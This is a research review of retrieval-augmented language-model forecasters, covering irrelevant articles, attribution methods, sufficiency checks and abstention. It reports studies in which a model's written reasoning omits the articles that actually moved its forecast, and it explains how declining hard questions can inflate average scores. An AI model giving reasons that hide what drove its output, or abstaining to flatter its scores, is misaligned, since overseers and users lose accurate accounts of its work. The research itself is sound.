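Better searching helped every model, with scores improving by 0.011 to 0.016 when it used the articles found after training (compare across each row). With the same articles, the trained model beat the untrained one by about 0.06 (compare the last two rows), so most of the gain came from how it turned evidence into probabilities.

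Some of that gain had nothing to do with articles, since the trained model was still better by 0.035 without any. The untrained model's score of 0.801 is worse than it would get by spreading the probability evenly, so training probably fixed some general overconfidence. The remaining 0.025 or so appeared only when the models had articles to read.

That 0.025 could come from greater resistance to irrelevant articles, better use of informative ones, or a correction for overconfidence that matters more when the model has text to read. The gain from searching is also ambiguous, because the newer sets may contain more useful articles, fewer useless ones, or both. With the frozen sets, researchers could easily test resistance directly by adding the same irrelevant articles to each set and checking whether the trained model's forecasts move less than the untrained model's.

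Training on outcomes may teach models to ignore irrelevant text, because it penalises them for reacting to it, but the penalty is weak. If the correct forecast is 0.30, a push to 0.40 worsens the Brier score by only 0.01 on average. Whenever the event happens, the push improves the score, and training reinforces the mistake. A model would therefore need many questions to learn to resist irrelevant text.

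*Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) describes a method that avoids this element of luck by rewarding an agent for the quality of its reasoning, without using the outcome. Such a reward could penalise a forecast that moved because of an irrelevant article, even if the move happened to make the forecast more accurate, as long as the judge recognises that the article is irrelevant.

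Training details can also distort probabilities in ways unrelated to the evidence. A common version of the reinforcement learning method divides each reward by the spread of rewards among attempts at the same question. When Ye and colleagues used a logarithmic score as the reward, this step made the model overconfident. Its Brier score was 0.779 with the step and 0.687 without it, while accuracy did not differ significantly.

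They also retrained GLM-4.5-Air with the method of Chandak and colleagues, in which the model doesn't search during training but learns from a fixed set of zero to five retrieved passages per question. This is the closest forecasting counterpart to training on noisy question-answering inputs, since the passages are whatever the search returned. The Brier score worsened from 0.731 to 0.765 on the main test but improved from 0.612 to 0.583 on a second benchmark, FutureX. The retrained model searched and read less than before, which may have left it with less evidence. On the main test it also gave a probability for only one outcome, and the team split the remainder evenly among the others, which may have hurt its score.

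## Trials of tracing a forecast to its sources

If developers knew which article had moved a forecast, they could check that article and drop it if it was irrelevant. Researchers can now trace forecasts to articles, at least roughly. No published trial seems to have removed the traced articles and scored the new forecasts, so it is unknown whether tracing reduces the distortion.

### The leave-one-out test

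The simplest way to trace a forecast is to remove one article and forecast again. Suppose a forecaster reads four articles before estimating whether a retailer will file for bankruptcy. They are a newswire report of a missed payment to suppliers, a newspaper's rewrite of that report, a feature on the retailer's logo, and a report that the retailer has secured a new loan. The test works like this:

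1. Give the model all four articles, run it ten times and average the forecasts.
2. Remove one article, keep the rest of the prompt the same, and average ten more forecasts.
3. Put the article back and repeat step 2 for each of the others.
4. Subtract each new average from the first one.

influence of article i = p(all articles) − p(all articles except i)

The results below are invented. A positive influence means that the article raised the forecast.

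| Articles in the prompt | Average forecast | Influence of the missing article |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.42 | |
| Without the newswire report | 0.43 | −0.01 |
| Without the newspaper's rewrite | 0.41 | +0.01 |
| Without the logo feature | 0.34 | +0.08 |
| Without the loan report | 0.55 | −0.13 |

The repeated runs are needed because forecasts vary by chance. Lu and Zhang found that two runs of Qwen-vanilla on the same question differed by 0.06 on average. If that variation follows a normal distribution, one run has a standard deviation of about 0.05. Two single runs would then have to differ by about 0.15 before chance became an unlikely explanation. For averages of ten runs, a difference of about 0.05 is enough, and of the four articles, only the logo feature and the loan report meet that threshold.

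Testing four articles this way takes 50 runs, and testing the fifteen summaries in the Halawi pipeline would take 160. The test also misses part of an article's effect when an agent chooses its own searches. If the logo feature led the agent to search for more news about branding, the results of that search would still be in the final prompt after the feature was removed.

### Articles that cover for each other

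Suppose that removing both reports of the missed payment lowers the forecast from 0.42 to 0.24. The missed payment then had the largest effect of all, but this test shows no effect because it removes only one report at a time, and either report is enough to keep the forecast at 0.42.

Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, measured how often this happens in questions about long documents. They used questions that a model had answered correctly and whose documents stated a necessary fact more than once. They first masked only the passage that the benchmark listed as the source, then every passage containing the fact. Across four models, 41% to 56% of the answers stayed correct after the first step but not the second. Each model had only 25 to 32 such questions, so the percentages are rough. The team also found copies automatically and masked them together, which closed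 78% of the gap between the two steps. A forecasting system could likewise group reprints of a story and remove each group as a unit.

*Jevidence* (Cheng, Geuter and colleagues, 2026) compared leave-one-out with a faster method on 3,279 classification questions, counting how often each method's top choice was a passage that people had marked as evidence. On questions where removing one marked passage lowered the model's probability by at least 0.05, leave-one-out was 1 to 5 percentage points behind the faster method. On the rest, which included questions with redundant evidence, it was 20 to 42 points behind.

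The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit, handles copies better. It adds the articles one at a time in every possible order and averages how much each one changes the forecast. With the logo feature and the loan report already in the prompt, whichever payment report comes first raises the forecast by 0.18 and the other adds nothing, so each payment report gets a credit of 0.09. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the same contrast for teams of AI agents in which every agent has an identical copy. Copies should get equal credit, but leave-one-out fails because the remaining copy does the removed agent's work.

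An exact Shapley calculation needs a forecast for every subset of the articles. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) gives six documents as an example of a feasible number. Six documents have 64 subsets, while fifteen have 32,768. In *ContextCite*, Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) instead tested a random sample of subsets and fitted a simple model that scores each source. With only 32 subsets, their scores predicted the effect of removing sources at least as well as the alternatives they tried.

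### Does the written reasoning reveal the source?

Reading a forecaster's written reasoning would be a much easier way to trace a forecast to its sources if the reasoning reflected which articles had mattered. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) tested whether it does, using Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a small model trained for forecasting. The model answers open-ended questions, such as which court will hold a rapper's first hearing, and states the probability that its answer is right.

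The team removed the articles for 354 questions one at a time, for a total of 1,303 removals. They ran each prompt three times and averaged the stated probabilities. Removing an article moved the probability by more than 0.05 in 460 cases (35%). In 107 of those cases, the written reasoning changed no more than it did between runs of the same prompt. Across all removals, the rank correlation between the change in reasoning and the change in probability was only 0.215.

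Some of the 107 cases are probably noise. If Eternis-Forecaster varied as much between runs as Qwen-vanilla, about a quarter of all removals would pass the 0.05 threshold even if no article had any effect. In those cases, the reasoning would probably stay the same. Eternis-Forecaster may be steadier, but the team doesn't report how much its probabilities vary when the input stays the same.

The measure of reasoning is also crude. It compares the words and character sequences in two texts, so it could miss the loss of one crucial sentence. Removing an article can change the answer as well as the confidence in it, so the probabilities aren't always for the same claim.

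The model acknowledged the influence of fabricated articles much more often than that of real ones. When the team added one misleading article to each of 489 questions, the model adopted the false evidence and mentioned it in 81% of them. It adopted the evidence without mentioning it in only 12 questions. A new and striking claim is easy to mention, whereas a background article may have a small effect that the model never gives as a reason. The team didn't sort the real articles by relevance, so the experiment can't show whether the unacknowledged influence came from useless articles or from good evidence.

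### Reading the model's activations

Sarfati and colleagues also looked for signs of influence inside the model. As a language model processes text, each of its layers computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. A probe is a small classifier that learns to predict something from these numbers while the model itself stays unchanged. This probe predicts whether the forecaster's answer will turn out to be correct. It takes a weighted average, h, of the activations in one of the middle layers and converts it to a probability:

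P(answer is correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Training on questions with known outcomes sets the weights w, the constant b and the amount of attention each token gets in the average.

The probe's output followed the forecaster's stated probability more closely than the written reasoning did. When the team added or removed an article, the sizes of the changes in the probe's output and the stated probability had a rank correlation of 0.565. Both changed in the same direction in 84% of all cases, and in 79% of the 107 cases where the reasoning stayed the same.

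The figures 0.565 and 0.215 are not directly comparable, because the higher one includes the 489 fabricated articles, which may have caused larger and more easily tracked changes, while the lower one covers only removals. Random variation between runs could also have raised the higher figure, since it may change both the activations and the stated probability even when the missing article had no effect.

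The probe gives only one number for the whole forecast, so someone still has to remove each article and run the model again to identify which one influenced it. The probe's output also changes when the articles change, so it doesn't give a forecast free of distortion. A related probe was better calibrated than the model's stated probabilities (ECE of 0.044 versus 0.093), but that test didn't vary the number of irrelevant articles. *SIFT* (2026) warns more generally that detectors based on activations can rely on features that only happen to accompany faithful reasoning.

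### Forecasts that are mostly fixed before the reasoning

A model's written reasoning may be a poor guide to the sources of its forecast because much of the forecast is settled before the reasoning is written. Sarfati and colleagues tested this on a larger, 32-billion-parameter model from the same family. They inserted an empty reasoning section so that the model had to answer immediately, then compared its answers with those it gave after reasoning freely.

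The model's immediate answer matched its most common reasoned answer for 67% of questions in the main test set, and for 64% and 56% in two other sets. Reasoning barely changed the model's stated confidence and raised accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points on the main set. When the immediate answer was wrong, reasoning corrected it 4% of the time.

The model had already processed any articles in the prompt before it gave its immediate answer, so an irrelevant article could have shifted the forecast before the model wrote any reasoning. If so, telling the model to weigh each article in its reasoning may not undo much of the shift. This is a guess, because the team didn't add or remove articles in this test. Reasoning also changed the answer on about a third of the questions, so it may still help.

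### What a citation establishes

Cohen-Wang and colleagues distinguish sources that cause a model to make a statement from sources that support the statement. Citations usually concern support. In the bankruptcy example, a forecaster could accurately cite the missed payment as a reason for its forecast of 0.42, even though the logo feature had raised that forecast by 0.08. A reader can check that the cited report exists and describes a missed payment. But the citation doesn't show how much the report changed the forecast, or whether uncited articles also affected it.

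Adding citations after the model has answered can make the influence of irrelevant evidence harder to see. *MegaMem* (2026) describes a system that removes unused or unsupportive documents from its list of sources once the answer is fixed. This shortened the average list from 5.00 documents to 2.31 without changing answer quality, because the removal cannot alter the answer. If a forecaster did the same, the logo feature would disappear from the list but its effect on the forecast would remain.

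Cheng and colleagues designed their method to find passages relevant to the question, regardless of the model's answer. It found marked evidence fairly well even when the model answered wrongly. That helps a person check an answer, but a method that finds relevant passages would miss the logo feature.

Better citations don't necessarily come with better answers. *GenerationPrograms* (2025) reports large gains in citation quality on two question-answering datasets, but answer correctness fell by 2% and 7%. Forecasting benchmarks give little incentive to explain forecasts accurately. In Prophet Arena, for example, Yang, Mahns and colleagues store each model's written rationale but score only its probabilities.

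### From tracing to better forecasts

The closest evidence that tracing can improve results comes from question answering. Cohen-Wang and colleagues had Llama-3-8B answer questions from a full text, found the sentences that had most influenced each answer, and had the model answer again from those sentences alone. Its answers improved on both datasets they tried. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) reports a similar improvement on one of those datasets, using a method that estimates influence with much less computation.

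That approach keeps influential text and discards the rest, which makes sense when the text contains the answer and the model has mostly found it. But if an irrelevant article has moved a forecast, that article is the text to discard. With the leave-one-out scores from the bankruptcy example, the method would keep the logo feature and the loan report and discard both reports of the missed payment.

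Removing the most influential articles instead would be just as bad, because the most influential article may be the best evidence. Tracing can shorten the list of articles to check, but someone or something still has to judge whether each one is diagnostic by estimating its likelihood ratio. LEAP makes that judgment for each document from the start, so it avoids a problem described by Chen and colleagues, that reading documents together tends to obscure each one's effect.

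Removing text can also do harm. In a question-answering test in *Signed but Steerable* (2026), keeping only the three best sentences lowered the share of correct answers from 75% to 44%. The answer was still in 96% of the shortened texts, but the model declined to answer far more often. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026) reports fewer poor answers after removing text that contributed little, but also some loss of important information.

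Sarfati and colleagues generated a forecast without each article, on questions with known outcomes, but they didn't report whether the forecasts became more accurate. To test whether removing irrelevant articles helps, researchers would need to trace the influential articles, have a judge who doesn't know the outcome pick out the irrelevant ones, and score new forecasts made without them. They would also need a comparison group with the same number of articles removed at random, because an improvement might come simply from reading fewer documents, as it could have with Lu and Zhang's small models.

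## Trials of abstaining or falling back when evidence is insufficient

If a search finds nothing useful, a question-answering system can reply "I don't know". Researchers have tried several ways to make models do this at the right moments, with mixed success. A forecaster usually has to give a number even then, so it also needs a good one to fall back on.

### Sufficient context

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines retrieved text as sufficient if it contains enough information for a plausible answer to the question. *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025) gives the example of a question about which laboratory's room 404 gave the "Page Not Found" error its name. A passage explaining what causes 404 errors is on topic but insufficient. A passage that names CERN is sufficient, and so is one that names the wrong laboratory,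 because the definition doesn't require the answer to be true. A system can therefore check sufficiency without knowing the right answer. Gemini 1.5 Pro's judgments of sufficiency matched human labels in 93% of 115 test cases.

Adding documents made the models of 2024 abstain less. In one comparison, Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84% of questions without documents and 52% with them, and Gemini 1.5 Pro went from 100% to 19%. Some of this drop was appropriate, since the documents often contained the answer. More worryingly, Google's Gemma answered 10.2% of questions wrongly without documents and 66.1% wrongly with insufficient ones. However, the second figure covers only questions for which the retrieved documents were insufficient. Those questions may be harder, so the documents may not have caused the whole rise.

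Abstaining whenever the text is insufficient would lose many right answers, because models got 35% to 62% of such questions right. Joren and colleagues therefore combined the sufficiency label with the model's own confidence and abstained when the combined score was low. For the same share of questions answered, this raised Gemma's accuracy by over 10 points at best on one dataset but did not improve it on another. The team also tried to train a small Mistral model to abstain by fine-tuning it on examples in which a fifth of the answers were "I don't know", but it then abstained less often, on about 2% of questions or fewer, compared with 9% to 12% before.

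### Detecting gaps before the model answers

Telling a model to abstain when evidence is insufficient does not yet work reliably. In *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence*, Chen, Hua and Xiao (2026) told twelve open models to reply "unanswerable" if the documents lacked the answer. The models still answered 40.0% to 99.3% of the questions with insufficient evidence, and refused up to 29.7% of those with sufficient evidence. The largest model, Qwen3-32B, answered 48.7% of the questions with insufficient evidence, not much better than Qwen3-0.6B at 53.7%.

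The team's alternative, RINSE, judges the evidence before the model writes anything. It adds up three scores:

1. **Coverage:** whether each part of the question has a match somewhere in the passages.
2. **Answer text:** whether a small question-answering model finds a phrase in any passage that it prefers to "no answer".
3. **Joint reading:** whether a 1.5-billion-parameter model's activations, after it reads the best five passages together, resemble those for sufficient evidence.

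The team tested RINSE on pairs in which only one side had enough evidence to answer the question. RINSE scored that side higher 83.7% of the time, averaged over six datasets, where guessing would give 50%. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, asked directly whether the evidence was sufficient, scored 78.4%. The comparison favours RINSE's graded score, because Luna could only answer yes or no and often gave both sides the same label, which counted as half a success.

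RINSE worked less well when used to decide whether the twelve models should answer at all. With it, they answered 51.1% of the cases with insufficient evidence, down from 63.6%, but also answered fewer of the cases with sufficient evidence, 78.3% instead of 86.1%.

One of the six datasets, NeoQA, is closer to forecasting because its news events are invented, so no model can remember them. RINSE scored 77.3% on it. Four methods that relied on an answer the model had already generated scored between 50.3% and 52.0%, so they hardly detected missing evidence. RINSE's own answer-text score also did no better than chance, because the remaining articles still contained plausible answers after the necessary fact was gone.

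In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, Setiawan (2026) got much better results from prompting when evidence was missing. Three models with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters answered at most about 1% of questions when none of the five on-topic passages they were given contained the answer. Setiawan required each reply to state either "answer" or "abstain", which may have helped. The task may also have been easier than Chen, Hua and Xiao's, because many of their insufficient cases kept part of the necessary evidence.

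The same models answered 41.6% of questions when Setiawan edited one passage to support a wrong answer. A sufficiency check can't catch this false evidence because the passage appears to answer the question. Having the models abstain when the answer differed from their memory cut the rate to 13.3%. But it also cut the answer rate with good passages from 79.3% to 33.4%.

### When the labels are wrong

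Scoring abstention requires knowing which sets of documents were insufficient. Some evaluations label a set insufficient if it lacks the gold passages that annotators marked. Kochergin and Konovalov (2026), in *Better Retrievers, Worse Labels*, tested this rule with four search methods. Excluding borderline cases, 68% of the sets without a gold passage were truly insufficient with the weakest method, but only 10% were with the strongest, because better methods found the answer in passages that nobody had marked.

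Those percentages rely on a language model's judgment. A blind check by Claude Opus 5.5 gave a smaller fall, from 70% to 21%, but the direction is well supported. Under the faulty labels, a model loses credit for correctly using a good passage and gains credit for refusing to answer. The labels also understated how well the models judged whether a question was answerable, by up to 0.19 in AUROC. In a separate test on real search results, Chen, Hua and Xiao used annotated passages, so some of their "insufficient" sets may have contained the answer too.

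Forecasting has no gold passages, so labeling evidence as insufficient would require someone to judge how much each article should change the probability.

### What abstaining means for a forecast

A sufficiency check applied literally would make a forecaster abstain on nearly everything, since news from before an event rarely settles the outcome. In the closest forecasting result, Sarfati and colleagues sorted open-ended questions by whether the retrieved news mentioned the correct answer. Their 8-billion-parameter forecaster was right 86% to 94% of the time when the news mentioned the answer and 26% to 33% when it didn't. The gap may arise because questions whose answers are already in the news are easier, and nobody can apply this test until the outcome is known.

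A better test for a forecaster is whether the documents contain evidence that favors one outcome over another. If they don't, the forecaster should, by Bayes' rule, keep the probability it held before reading them. It still answers the question, much like the models Liu and colleagues trained to answer from memory when no passage helps. A relevance cutoff strict enough to exclude every article has the same effect.

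Suppose a retailer's true chance of bankruptcy this year is 0.30, given everything the forecaster knows, and the search returns only the feature article about its logo. The table uses invented numbers to compare the possible responses.

| Response | Forecast | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Use the feature as evidence | 0.39 | 0.218 |
| Return the no-retrieval forecast | 0.30 | 0.210 |
| Return the base rate for all retailers | 0.05 | 0.273 |
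| Search again and find useful news | 0.90 or 0.15 | 0.120 |
| Decline, with the benchmark filling in 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.250 |

In the fourth row, the second search has a one-in-five chance of finding news that justifies a forecast of 0.90, and otherwise finds news that justifies 0.15. Searching again gives the best score because it is the only response that adds information. If the second search returned only more logo features, and the model counted them as evidence, the forecast would get worse.

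The no-retrieval forecast does well in this example because it is correct by assumption. If it were 0.60 instead, its expected score would be 0.30, worse than the base rate's.

### Memory or the base rate?

*Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) compared forecasts made without retrieval against a base rate on about 1,500 Polymarket questions that resolved after June 2025. The base rate was the share of those questions that resolved Yes, which a forecaster wouldn't know in advance.

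| Forecaster | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Four Claude models | 0.183 to 0.192 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.210 |
| Base rate | 0.216 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.234 |

The Claude models beat the base rate by a small margin, Qwen2.5-32B did not differ significantly from it, and Qwen2.5-7B did worse than it. A base rate may therefore be the safer fallback for a small model. Three of the Claude models have training data that runs past June 2025, which may have included some outcomes and improved their scores. But the fourth, Claude Opus 4.1, had the best score, and its training data ends in March 2025.

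Other questions are much harder to answer from memory. In the live test by Alur and colleagues, even a constant forecast of 0.5 would have been a better fallback than the forecast without search.

Bhaskara, Gupta and Yeon (2026), in *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts*, looked for signs that a forecast from memory is likely to be bad. They asked four models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, about 1,300 prediction markets from 2023 and 2024. Each model gave a probability for each market and reported whether it remembered the outcome. For each forecast, the team checked how well the model had remembered the ten most similar past markets.

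False memories were associated with larger errors than missing ones. Remembering the wrong outcome for all ten markets was associated with a Brier score 0.20 worse than remembering the right outcome but getting some details wrong. Remembering none of them was associated with a score 0.07 worse than that same baseline. By this estimate, three false memories out of ten would be associated with a score about 0.06 worse. A model that wrongly remembers similar retailers going bankrupt might therefore forecast less accurately than one that remembers nothing about them.

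This study is observational, and the paper is unclear about what it measured. The main text describes forecasts of later events, but the appendix describes forecasts of the past markets, most of which the models could have seen in training. If the appendix is right, the result may partly mean that a model with one false memory tends to have others on the same subject. For markets that were still open, the team could compare forecasts only with market prices, and better recall was associated with forecasts slightly closer to the price.

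Even so, false memories are a good reason to check a no-retrieval forecast before relying on it. A search that finds no useful news about this retailer could still confirm what happened to similar retailers. The study didn't test such a check.

### When to search, and how much

*TimeSeek* is the broadest comparison of forecasting with and without search, covering ten models and 150 markets at five stages of each market's life. Search improved every model's overall score but worsened scores in 6 of the 50 combinations of model and stage. It helped all ten models in macroeconomics but hurt seven of them in politics. On political markets, GPT-5.2's Brier score was almost the same as the market's without search, but 48% worse than the market's with it.

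A system could therefore skip the search on some topics and rely on memory. But each topic had only 30 markets and the results have no confidence intervals, so a rule based on them might not work on new questions.

More searching didn't steadily improve forecasts either. Claude Opus 4.5 did best relative to the market when it ran four to seven searches, and did worse when it ran more. It chose how many searches to run and may have run more on harder questions, so the extra searches may not have caused the decline. A fair test would assign the number of searches at random. Searching again could still be worthwhile, but the missed facts in *ForecastGym* suggest switching to a different search service rather than reusing the same one.

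### Declining the hard questions

Declining questions can improve a forecaster's average score without improving any forecast. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives an example with 50 questions about coin tosses and 50 about events with a 5% chance. A forecaster that always gives the correct base rate has an expected Brier score of 0.25 on the first group and 0.0475 on the second, or about 0.149 overall. If it declines the coin tosses, its average improves to 0.0475.

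Halawi and colleagues tested letting their system abstain on real forecasting questions. They scored it only on forecasts that met certain conditions, and scored the human crowd on the same questions.

| Forecasts included | System | Crowd |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.179 | 0.149 |
| At least five relevant articles | 0.175 | 0.143 |
| First three forecast dates only | 0.185 | 0.161 |
| Crowd forecast between 0.3 and 0.7 | 0.238 | 0.240 |
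| All three conditions | 0.240 | 0.247 |

The second row comes closest to abstaining for lack of evidence. Requiring five relevant articles improved the system's average slightly, but the crowd's improved slightly more, so the remaining questions were probably just easier. In the last row, the system beats the crowd. Its average is much worse than in the first row because it kept the uncertain questions, on which everyone scores badly.

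Results for a forecaster that declines questions should therefore include how many it answered and compare it with other forecasters on the same questions. It also helps to adjust scores for question difficulty, as ForecastBench does, according to Epoch AI, a research group that republishes its scores.

Researchers have tested no-retrieval forecasts, base rates and declining to forecast on real forecasting questions, but mostly by applying one policy to every question in a set. *TimeSeek* proposes choosing for each question whether to forecast directly, search first or adopt the market price, but doesn't test a rule for doing so. Such a rule would require identifying useless search results before the outcome is known, and researchers haven't tested the sufficiency detectors built for question answering on that task.
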